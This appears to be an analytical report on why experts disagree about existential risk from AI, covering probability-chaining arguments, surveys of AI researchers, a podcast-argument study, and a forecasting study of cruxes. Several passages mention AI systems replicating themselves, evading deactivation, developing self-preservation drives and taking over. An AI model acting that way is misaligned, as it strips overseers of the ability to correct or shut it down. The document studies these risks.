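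Yudkowsky's example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who had listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Some invented numbers show how multiplying the chances for each stage can mislead. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a candidate is a strong campaigner, who passes each stage 95% of the time, and an 80% chance that he is a weak one, who passes each stage 40% of the time. Before the race, his chance of passing any particular stage is 51%. Multiplying six chances of 51% gives 1.8%, but his real chance of passing all six stages is 15%. A candidate who has passed five stages is almost certainly strong, so his chance of passing the sixth is 92%.

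Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that Carlsmith's 5% estimate comes largely from this fallacy. Anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. For a three-premise version, Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. When he quickly estimated all six premises, he got 69%, and he took the drop as a sign that he hadn't fully escaped the fallacy.

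He also thinks the fifth premise nearly follows from the fourth, because he expects few AI systems to be capable of doing a trillion dollars of damage but not of killing everyone. Carlsmith replied that he was sympathetic to this and had been considering a higher probability for the fifth premise.

Carlsmith had listed the fallacy among the possible biases in his report, and had tried a three-premise version himself. That version also came to about 5%, but it is a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. His main reply to Soares is that some predictions do require many things to happen. For example, a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning during a shark attack should get a tiny probability. If a hidden factor links the steps, as campaigning skill did for Trump, Carlsmith would make it a separate premise.

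He suggested a few such factors for AI, including a fast takeoff and a generally incompetent civilisation. But he saw no real-world reason why difficult alignment should be correlated with early AI or a poor response from society. The best link he could find was Yudkowsky's reliability, since being right about one of these questions would make Yudkowsky more likely to be right about the others.

Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate of the odds of reviving frozen bodies "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman points out that he had used conditional probabilities throughout. He admits that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps succeeding and adjust the later probabilities far enough, and he takes this as a reason to trust such estimates less. But he still thinks listing the steps is better than guessing the total. Businesses use this method to estimate what share of visitors will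 become customers, and he says it works much better than a single guess.

Conditional probabilities do not determine which outcome should be the default. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* objected that a 5% risk means being about 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed far too confident. Soares instead treats disaster as the default, with humanity surviving only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers approach it seriously and competently. With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith answers that humanity might survive even if one condition fails, for instance if a mediocre research community solves an easy version of the problem.

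*A model based approach to AI existential risk* describes a discussion whose participants thought that Carlsmith's model was biased towards optimism, but that simply switching to Soares's kind of chain would also be a mistake. Hidden factors matter just as much in that chain. Soares accepts that the things humanity must get right are correlated, because a civilisation competent enough to manage one is more likely to manage the rest. He says his estimate of survival cannot fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence, however many requirements he adds.

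## Which beliefs go together among AI researchers

Few surveys measure how strongly AI researchers' answers are correlated, because most have other purposes. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes a survey in which a University College London team asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" The answers differed greatly from the headlines about existential danger. One open question can show what is on researchers' minds, but not whether those who expect fast progress also think alignment is hard.

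Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. Each expert picked three top concerns, and the choices were widely scattered. 26.8% of the experts chose the most popular, AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, compared with the 12.5% expected for each risk from random picking. The experts rated severity only for risks they knew well, so fewer of them rated both risks in any given pair. They also saw one another's answers between rounds and could change their own, so a correlation in the final ratings might partly result from the procedure.

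### Nine statements about AI

Field's survey is more useful here because Field asked the same people about several beliefs. Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections from 42 interviews in which AI experts had responded to arguments for existential risk, then turned the top nine into statements. Respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. The table gives the share who agreed with each statement and the average rating in each profession.

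| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
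| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

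Field then drew a network with a line between any two beliefs whose correlation was at least 0.25 and had a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a correlation at least that strong by chance if the two beliefs are actually uncorrelated. Two clusters in this network correspond to the two worldviews Field describes. The "tool" cluster contains the statements that AIs will be tools, that the risks are overstated and that people can always turn AIs off. The "agent" cluster contains the statements that AIs will develop drives of their own and that researchers should be concerned.

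The network also includes a question about when people *should* build AGI, and Field found that answers to it had some of the survey's strongest correlations. People who wanted AGI soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, and people who thought it should never be built rated the statement 1.8. But the question is about preferences, so someone who wants AGI to come late may still expect it in three years.

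### How strong the links are

The links are probably not due to chance. Nine statements make 36 pairs, and if every true correlation were zero, chance would produce an average of fewer than one pair that reached 0.25. But a correlation of 0.25 is weak, since one answer accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. If answers followed a normal distribution, someone in the upper half on one statement would have a 58% chance of being in the upper half on the other, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Some links are stronger than this minimum, but the network shows their strength only by how bold the lines are.

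The network also makes the nine beliefs look more closely connected than they are, because Field chose its five statements for their strong correlations. The four left out include the statement about AI welfare, which Field says hardly correlates with the rest, and the statement that AGI is too far away to worry about, although Field calls that one "highly correlated with other beliefs". The appendix plots the correlations for these two statements but not for the five in the network.

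Even the two clusters may partly reflect how the statements were worded. Suppose AI experts differ only in how worried they are. Worried experts would agree that AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and that researchers should be concerned, and disagree with the three "tool" statements. The two "agent" statements would then correlate positively with each other, as would the three "tool" statements, while every correlation between the two sets would be negative. Field's rule, taken literally, draws only positive correlations, so the network would show two separate clusters even though the experts differed only in degree of worry. If Field had asked whether these drives will *fail* to emerge, that statement would have landed in the "tool" cluster.

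Field reports no formal cluster analysis, and the network groups statements rather than people, so it cannot show that respondents fall into two camps. Showing that would take different statistical tests. Some respondents must hold beliefs from both clusters. Since 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% agreed with both, assuming everyone rated both statements. These two beliefs are compatible, because someone can think a 5% risk deserves attention and also think that calling it 50% overstates it.

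The written answers also include worries that fit neither description. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent named the idea that it comes from rogue AI, and said it really comes from slowly accumulating harms to society, such as fake news and inequality. Another was more worried about "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

The nine statements also don't cover all four cruxes. Two of them concern goal-directedness, and the off-switch statement mixes goal-directedness with alignment difficulty and institutional competence. None directly addresses takeoff speed or institutional competence, so the survey cannot show whether people who expect a fast takeoff also distrust institutions. Two of the five statements in the network, on whether the risks are overstated and whether researchers should be concerned, are closer to conclusions than to cruxes, and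 a person's conclusions should correlate with her reasons for them.

### Safety researchers and everyone else

The professions disagree most about whether the risks are overstated and whether people can always turn AIs off. Safety researchers average 1.29 on the off-switch statement and academics average 2.93, a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations. Their averages on whether drives for self-preservation will emerge are 3.71 and 3.35, a gap of only about a third of a standard deviation. They are also fairly close on whether AIs will be tools without goals. The professions therefore differ much less on the two statements most directly about whether AI will be a tool or an agent than on whether people can control it. Many academics seem to expect AI systems to have drives of their own but still think people will be able to switch them off.

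The sample includes very few safety researchers, though. Field reports that they made up 9.3% of respondents, while academics made up 66.3% and industry researchers 16.3%. These percentages fit a total of 86 people rather than 111, perhaps because some respondents stopped before the end. The safety researchers' nine average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that they come from only seven people. If so, the average of 1.29 for the off-switch statement means that the seven ratings add up to nine, so none of the seven agreed with it. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship in Cambridge, where Field carried out the survey, and they may have influenced one another's views.

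Even so small a group can affect the correlations if it is extreme enough. Suppose that, within each profession, a person's answer about the off switch revealed nothing about her answer on whether the risks are overstated. Mixing seven safety researchers with 69 academics and industry professionals would still produce a correlation between the two answers. The safety researchers are about 1.6 points below the others on the first statement and 1.8 points below on the second. If w is their share of the sample, the correlation is

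w(1 − w) × (1.6 × 1.8)/(1.32 × 1.19) ≈ 0.15

where 1.32 and 1.19 are the standard deviations of the two answers. That is more than half of the 0.25 needed for a line in the network. The "tool" cluster therefore can't be entirely due to the safety researchers, but they may account for much of its weaker links. Correlations among the academics alone would settle this, and Field doesn't give them.

### Familiarity with the arguments

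Field also asked respondents how well they knew some AI safety terms. The two most relevant here are instrumental convergence and scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people). The table shows how familiarity with each term correlates with agreement.

| Familiarity with | AIs will be tools | Risks are overstated | Can always turn AIs off | Drives will emerge | Researchers should be concerned |
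|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.12 | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| Scalable oversight | −0.18 | −0.21 | −0.25 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Instrumental convergence | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.30 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

People who know the specialist terms are less likely to hold the "tool" beliefs. For example, only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from rejecting its premises, and points out that 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence. (The abstract's claim that only 21% had heard of it can't be right, since by the same count 37% knew at least a little about it.)

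But the correlations don't support this explanation very well. The strongest is −0.30, or 9% of the variation. In a sample of 111, a correlation needs a magnitude above about 0.19 to be statistically significant at the 0.05 level, and none of the correlations for the alignment problem, the best-known of the three terms, reaches that. Familiarity is also almost unrelated to whether people think researchers should be concerned. The causation may also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about instrumental convergence. And safety researchers know these terms from their work, so the correlations partly reflect how they differ from everyone else.

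Field's experiment could in principle have helped distinguish these explanations. Respondents rated the statements, read one of four short texts chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Three of the texts were warnings about advanced technology, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article about AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents were slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was small enough that it could have been due to chance, and the four texts had similar effects. Respondents found Russell's text the most convincing.

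Field takes this as support for "robust, coherent and distinct worldviews" that resist new arguments, but the support is weak. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large difference between texts. The texts were also meant to take less than five minutes to read, and even an open-minded expert who has thought about AI for years might not change her mind in that time. The result doesn't support the idea that sceptics simply haven't met the arguments either, since reading one made little difference, though a few minutes' reading gives people much less than knowledge of the literature would.

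### How the beliefs connect in people's arguments

Correlations show which answers go together but not why. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak tried to find out by examining the arguments guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews with scientists and technology executives. They used language models to break each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises. They then used the models to pair each optimistic conclusion about a risk with each pessimistic one and look for the premises on which the two speakers disagreed.

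The first version of the study, from December 2025, found 82 conclusions about existential risk. The September 2026 revision found 209, which formed 9,182 opposed pairs. The models classified 82% of these pairs as incompatible, meaning that one person could not consistently hold both conclusions. For AI's effect on jobs, the figure was 37%. Optimists and pessimists about jobs often talk about different things, while people who disagree about existential risk usually contradict each other.

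Optimism about one risk also doesn't always come with optimism about others. Of the 1,047 conclusions about more than one topic, 174 were more hopeful about one topic than another. For example, the robotics researcher Sergey Levine thought the risks of current AI came more from unreliable systems and misuse than from systems being too capable. The models coded this as optimistic about existential risk and pessimistic about reliability.

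The speakers disagreed mostly about forecasts and causes, and hardly at all about values. The first version summed up the dispute about existential risk as "design vs. emergence". One side holds that engineers decide how an AI system behaves, and the other that its abilities and behaviour emerge from training in ways nobody can predict. If that were the one underlying disagreement, it would explain much of the bundling, because someone who believes in emergence has reason to expect surprises, doubt that engineers can keep control and distrust safety tests.

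The revised version makes a single underlying disagreement look less likely. In the first version, the models had to pick one "root" for each pair, the earliest conflict in the two arguments. The revision allows several roots, defined as disagreements that do not depend on any other. "Design versus emergence" now appears only as the researchers' own summary of the debate.

The two versions treat LeCun and Yampolskiy quite differently. In the first, the root of their disagreement was whether anyone can control advanced AI at all. In the revision, the models found seven disagreements between them, three of which were roots:

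- LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, with time to add safeguards at each step, while Yampolskiy expects systems that keep modifying themselves and escape permanent control.
- LeCun thinks that good AI systems could be used to stop rogue ones, while Yampolskiy thinks that an existential disaster allows no second chance.
- LeCun thinks that countermeasures always follow new technologies, while Yampolskiy denies that this pattern applies when the first failure may be the last.

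According to the models, the other four disagreements would disappear if the two men settled the first. One of the four is whether developers can guarantee that an AI system will obey its safeguards, so in the models a belief about control follows from a belief about how AI will develop. This is consistent with the logical link between takeoff speed and alignment difficulty. But a finding about how two arguments fit together does not show how often people who expect gradual progress are optimistic about control.

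The results also depend on the method of analysis. In the revision, the researchers extracted more than twice as many conclusions about existential risk from the same podcast, and Yampolskiy's argument shrank from 31 premises to eight. The first version reported that optimists relied more on forecasts and less on causal claims than pessimists did. In the revision, the mix of premises no longer differed significantly between the two groups once the researchers accounted for topic.

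In the revised version, the models extracted 200 arguments from 30 interview summaries. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of them and had minor reservations about the other four. They considered this a clear improvement on an earlier attempt, in which one of them had noticed altered premises. Their check is good evidence that the models reported the arguments accurately, but it doesn't test whether the models were right to judge two conclusions incompatible or identified the correct roots. Those judgments are harder, and people might well disagree about them too.

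A more basic problem with using the study as evidence of coherent worldviews is that its method assumes each speaker is trying to be coherent. When an argument has a gap, the models supply a premise that would fill it. In the first version, 96% of the arguments contained at least one such premise. An argument completed this way will look more coherent than what the speaker said, and possibly than what the speaker believes. The finding about values has the same weakness, because speakers left more than 90% of the moral premises unstated. For example, the models supplied "Humanity being destroyed is bad" for Yampolskiy. That is a safe assumption, but the models might miss a real difference in values if neither speaker mentioned it.

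Some disagreements were also hard to classify because they were about evidence rather than AI. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, argued on the podcast that claims about existential risk from AI are unfalsifiable and that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof. The researchers counted disputes about what is valid evidence as "evaluative", along with moral judgments, and they acknowledge that their categories don't separate disputes about evidence from disputes about AI itself. But a dispute about evidence could affect many answers at once. Two people who disagree about whether a theoretical argument can justify alarm will probably also disagree about takeoff, goal-directedness and alignment, because much of the case for worrying about each is theoretical.

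## What concerned and sceptical forecasters disagreed about

Surveys show which beliefs go together, but they rarely cover what would change people's minds. To find out, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to look for the cruxes between them in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in March 2024, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in December 2025.

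### How the study worked

The sceptics came from the Institute's 2022 tournament, where each had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters and two were subject experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some members of the concerned group.

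The organisers picked people who disagreed about the risk, so the study can show what separates people whose views are already far apart, but not how common either view is or how many people hold views in between.

The sceptics first read a series of essays on AI risk. Participants then argued on a private forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

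Organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions that took ten minutes each to forecast and four that took about an hour each. All but one would have an answer by about 2030. Participants estimated the probability of a "yes" to each question, and the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if the answer was "yes". The organisers calculated the risk if the answer was "no" from these estimates and each participant's overall estimate of the risk.

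"Existential catastrophe" here meant only extinction or a collapse that kept either the human population below one million or annual world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and productive would not count.

### Two months of argument

The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six said their reason was a development outside the study: governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Some sceptics raised their estimates and others lowered them.

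Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement. At the end, participants listed the best arguments for each side, and each group's summary of its opponents' case closely matched the opponents' own. But some people on both sides still felt misunderstood, and people may be able to summarise an argument without understanding it deeply.

The sceptics also disagreed a great deal among themselves. Their final estimates ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, a spread of 9.9 units of log-odds, while the two groups' medians were only 5.3 units apart. The highest estimate among the sceptics was close to the lowest in the concerned group, which was 2.4%.

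### How to measure a crux

A useful crux has an uncertain answer that would make a real difference to someone's estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues combine these two requirements in a measure called value of information, which is how much a person should expect the answer to change her estimate. They use a logarithmic scale, because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. If an answer moves someone's estimate from q to p, the size of the change is

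D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with base-10 logarithms. The value of information is the average of D after a "yes" and D after a "no", weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is.

In the report's example, Alice puts the risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. The sizes of these changes are 0.0080 and 0.0027, and weighting them by their probabilities gives a value of information of 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 = 0.0045.

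That number is hard to interpret on its own, so the researchers compare it with the value of the best possible question, whether AI will cause the catastrophe. Learning the answer would move Alice's forecast to 0% or 100%, and would be worth 0.217. Her question is worth about 2.1% of this maximum, similar to the concerned group's best questions.

Value of discrimination measures how much learning the answer to a question should reduce two people's disagreement. It is their current disagreement minus the disagreement they are expected to have once they know the answer. Disagreement is the sum of the divergences between their estimates in each direction, which simplifies to the difference between their probabilities times the difference between their log-odds. A question with a positive value is a "convergent crux", while one with a negative value is a "divergent crux" because its answer should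 increase their disagreement.

### The best convergent crux

The question that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan how to replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". When each sceptic was paired with each concerned participant, this was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs. For the other 72, the best was one of about twenty other questions.

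The claim that this crux would close about 5% of the gap comes from one typical pair, whom the report calls Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "yes" | 15% | 31.5% |
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Risk after a "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk after a "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% |

By the measure above, their disagreement is 0.493 now, and would be 0.696 after a "yes" and 0.401 after a "no". The researchers average the pair's log-odds for a "yes", which gives a 22% chance. The expected disagreement is then 0.466, or 5.3% less than now. In percentage points, the gap shrinks from 22.7 to about 21.7. (The report gives 21.5, which is what remains after taking 5.35% off the original gap.)

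Even this small convergence depends on averaging Yael's and Blake's probabilities of a "yes". Yael should not expect to change her mind in any particular direction, because if she did, she should change it now. She gives a "yes" a 31.5% chance, and her two possible future estimates, weighted by that chance, average 22.9%, which is her current estimate. She should therefore expect the gap to stay as wide as it is. Blake should expect it to shrink by almost 10%, because he thinks a "no" is more likely than she does, and a "no" would lower her estimate.

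Most of the expected convergence between the groups comes from a "no", which would lower the concerned group's median estimate to about 23%. A "yes" would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, to 1%, but the median sceptic thinks there is only a 1% chance of a "yes".

Rosenberg and colleagues expected most of the convergence between the two groups to come from a "no", which is only possible once the deadline passes. In October 2026, that is still more than four years away. A "yes" could come at any time before then, but people might dispute it. If a model rents servers from several companies so that switching off one copy doesn't stop the rest, someone could count that as evading deactivation. Someone else might expect it to break into secure computers, which is much harder.

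People who accepted a "yes" answer could still disagree about what it meant. One sceptic thought that models might only barely have the three abilities and that the discovery would prompt people to build better safeguards. Some concerned participants would be more worried because dangerous AI would have arrived sooner than they expected, while others would be less worried because the tests would have worked.

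### Different questions for each group

The table shows how much some of the questions were worth to the median member of each group, as a share of the maximum.

| Question about the period to 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Will at least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates? | 2.43% | 0% |
| Will two major powers be at war for a year or more? | 2.04% | 0% |
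| Will experts agree on an in-principle solution to alignment? | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Will evaluators find that AI can replicate and evade shutdown? | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| Will the median superforecaster put AI extinction risk at 5% or more? | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Will superforecasters be over 90% sure that technology able to wipe out humanity will exist by 2100? | 0% | 0.45% |

Each group would learn most from finding out whether people it already trusted had changed their minds. Beyond that, the concerned group mostly wanted to know about alignment. The sceptics doubted that anything could kill everyone, so they were more interested in lethal technology and in whether AI would start seeking power. A solution to alignment would lower the concerned group's median estimate to 2% but would not change the sceptics' median.

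Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups' top cruxes don't otherwise overlap, but this depends on the ranking method. They rank cruxes by value of information in absolute terms, which puts the question about replication and shutdown eighth for the sceptics. The same question comes second if cruxes are ranked by value of information as a share of the maximum.

Neither ranking is very reliable. One question was worth 0.90% to the median sceptic when participants spent an hour on it, but a nearly identical version answered in ten minutes was worth only 0.05%. The concerned group's answers could also change with more thought. Their median estimate of the risk if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents was 37% after ten minutes, but 17% after about an hour on a similar question. With only 11 people in each group, the order of most questions could easily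 be due to chance.

Six questions had no value to the median member of either group. One was whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030, and another was whether the US government would require tests before companies deploy AI systems. A third was whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed examples of AI models showing instrumental convergence. Both groups thought instrumental convergence mattered a great deal, but one concerned participant said it was so easy to demonstrate that such papers would not be news. A sceptic thought the papers would only show that nobody should trust AI to act on its own.

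### Would fast growth be good news?

The one question with a later deadline asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. It was worth 8.9% of the maximum to the median concerned participant, more than any other question, and 0.02% to the median sceptic. The groups' forecasts didn't overlap. The concerned participants put the chance of such growth between 15% and 75%, and the sceptics put it between 0.1% and 11.2%.

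But participants disagreed about whether this growth would be good or bad news. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Both groups were divided:

| Effect of very fast growth on the risk | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Raises it | 5 | 5 |
| Lowers it | 6 | 2 |
| No effect | 0 | 4 |

One concerned participant thought such growth would mean people had found a way to control very capable AI. Another reasoned that AI good enough to cause it would probably be superintelligent, so humanity's survival through the year would be reassuring. Those who thought growth would raise the risk argued that AI useful enough to produce it could soon be dangerous, or that a world sharing the same AI technology would be easier to disrupt.

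The participants are like the invented E's and F's in the first section. You could tell which group a participant was in from their growth forecast, even though participants had no shared belief that growth makes catastrophe more likely. The organisers chose the groups for their views on risk, so a gap in risk estimates was expected, but they didn't choose them for their views on growth. Both forecasts may depend on something else, such as how powerful a person expects AI to become this century.

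### Is there one crux behind the rest?

The conditional forecasts show that no single question on the list is behind the disagreement. For each of the 37 questions, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk is at least 13 times the sceptics', whether the answer is "yes" or "no". The groups come closest if AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two incidents, with medians of 17% for the concerned group and 1.3% for the sceptics. If the world economy grows by 15% in a year, the medians are 26% and 0.5%.

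This is good evidence against a single crux that people could observe by 2030. However, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to consider only one answer at a time, not several surprising answers together. Six cruxes that each looked weak alone, multiplying the odds by only 2.4, would together be enough to produce the gap between the groups.

The sceptics' low estimates also limited how important any question could seem. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of learning something that raises their estimate above 1%. A decisive question might also have no answer until long after 2030.

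People may also not know how an answer will change their estimates. The concerned participants mostly said that particular AI policies would make little difference to their estimates, but some lowered them considerably during the study when politicians began paying attention to AI risk.

### The next thousand years

At one participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about the longer term and a wider range of harms, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10. The table gives each group's median estimates of the chance that AI causes at least one of these harms. Medians for separate periods needn't add up to the median for the whole period.

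| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| The whole thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The groups' odds of an existential catastrophe by 2100 differ by a factor of 208, but they almost agree on the odds of a wider set of harms over a thousand years. Most of the narrowing comes from including milder disasters, which reduces the factor to about 6.5 for the same date. Extending the period to a thousand years then reduces it to 1.6. This weakens the case that the groups mainly disagree about timing, with the sceptics expecting similar trouble a few centuries later.

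The two groups also feared different outcomes, which the totals don't show. The concerned group's median probability that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 was 12%, compared with 0.02% for the sceptics. The sceptics' median was higher for a large fall in well-being by 2100 caused by people misusing AI, at 4% compared with 2%.

The two groups have similar expectations about when AI will overtake people at most mental work. The median forecaster in each group gave about a 90% chance that AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the groups disagree about when AI will go on to displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450, with three of the sceptics saying never.

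The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. Some important tasks might still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. Robots might improve much more slowly than software, and AI might run out of useful training data. Society might also decide not to deploy powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave this outcome a 20% chance by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 4%.

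Rosenberg and colleagues list three other sources of disagreement: how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The difficulty of killing everyone explains only part of the gap. The organisers also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, an outcome that survivors in remote places would not rule out. The median forecast was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics, so the groups' odds still differed by a factor of about 47.

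The sceptics argued that an AI system could have any of a huge number of goals, few of which would require getting rid of people. They added that violence is risky and uses up resources, and that systems trained on human data might pick up human values. The concerned group replied that people could die as a side effect of an AI using the Earth's resources for something else. They also argued that even a limited goal can give a system reason to seek power, and that sooner or later someone will build a system with an unlimited goal. They thought a cautious AI with strict limits on what it can do might be unable to stop such a system.

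Beliefs about timing affect this argument too. When asked for the sceptics' best points, a concerned participant called Stella noted that most stories of extinction involve one AI that is far smarter than all the others. If progress is gradual, there may be many AI systems of similar ability with different interests, and they might prefer to uphold existing laws and economic arrangements. Someone convinced by this could expect some AI systems to have dangerous goals and still think extinction unlikely.

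## Two camps or a continuum

The organisers picked the concerned and sceptical forecasters because they disagreed, so the gap between the two groups isn't evidence that opinion more widely splits into two camps. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites Field's survey as evidence of "two polarized camps" among AI experts in general, but Field's network can't support that claim because it grouped statements rather than people.

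Camps and a continuum would look different on a chart with one axis for each crux and one dot for each AI researcher. If researchers form camps, the dots make two clouds with few dots in between. If they differ only by degree, the dots make one long cloud, from people who are hopeful on every crux to people who are gloomy on every crux. The answers are correlated in both cases, so correlation alone is not evidence of camps.

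### Three models of correlated answers

Researchers mostly use three methods to summarise answers that go together:

| Method | What goes in | Main assumption | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor analysis | Correlations between answers | Everyone has a position on one or more continuous scales | How strongly each answer depends on each scale |
| Latent profile analysis | Each person's answers | Everyone belongs to one of a few hidden groups | The groups' sizes and average answers, and each person's probability of belonging to each |
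| Network estimation | Correlations between answers | Beliefs are linked directly to one another | The strength of each link |

With one factor, the model behind factor analysis is

xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

Here xᵢ is a person's answer to question i, η is her position on the hidden scale, and εᵢ is whatever else affects that answer. The loading λᵢ is how strongly the answer depends on η. For example, if η is general worry about AI, worried people will give gloomier answers to every question with a positive loading.

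A factor can summarise the answers well without being a real trait that causes them. *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation* (2020) describes a way to check. If the factor is the only cause the answers share, anything that affects them only through the factor must shift each answer in proportion to its loading, which is how strongly it depends on the factor. In Field's survey, the gap between safety researchers and academics was more than three times as large on the off-switch statement as on the self-preservation statement. If profession were related to both answers only through worry, the off-switch answer would have to depend on worry more than three times as strongly. That seems a large difference for two statements about the same danger, though the sample included so few safety researchers that chance could account for some of it.

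Latent profile analysis treats the population as a mixture of groups, each with its own average answers. Network estimation usually uses partial correlations, which measure how two beliefs correlate among people who agree about all the others. Field used ordinary correlations, so two beliefs may be linked in that network only because both depend on a third.

### Why correlations fit all three

Suppose there are two groups, and answers are unrelated within each. The groups make up shares w and 1 − w of the population, and their averages on question i differ by dᵢ. The covariance between answers to questions i and j then comes entirely from the difference between the groups:

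w(1 − w) × dᵢ × dⱼ

In the one-factor model, the covariance is λᵢ × λⱼ when the variance of η is set to 1. The two formulas agree for every pair of questions if λᵢ = dᵢ√(w(1 − w)). So one continuous scale can produce any pattern of covariances that two groups can produce.

The same holds for larger numbers of groups. The averages of three groups always lie on a two-dimensional plane, so two factors can reproduce their covariances. In general, K groups can have the same covariance matrix as K − 1 factors.

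Two hypothetical populations answer six questions about AI risk. In the first, half the people belong to a worried camp that averages +1 on every question, and half to an unworried camp that averages −1. In the second, people's level of worry follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In both, answers vary independently around the camp average or the person's level of worry with a variance of 1, so every answer has a total variance of 2 and every pair of answers has a correlation of 0.5. A network of beliefs can also match these figures, with a partial correlation of about 0.17 between every two beliefs.

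But the populations look very different when each person's six answers are added up. About 24% of people in the continuous population have a total within two points of zero, compared with 5% in the population with camps. Testing for camps therefore requires looking at how many people are in the middle, which can't be determined from the correlations.

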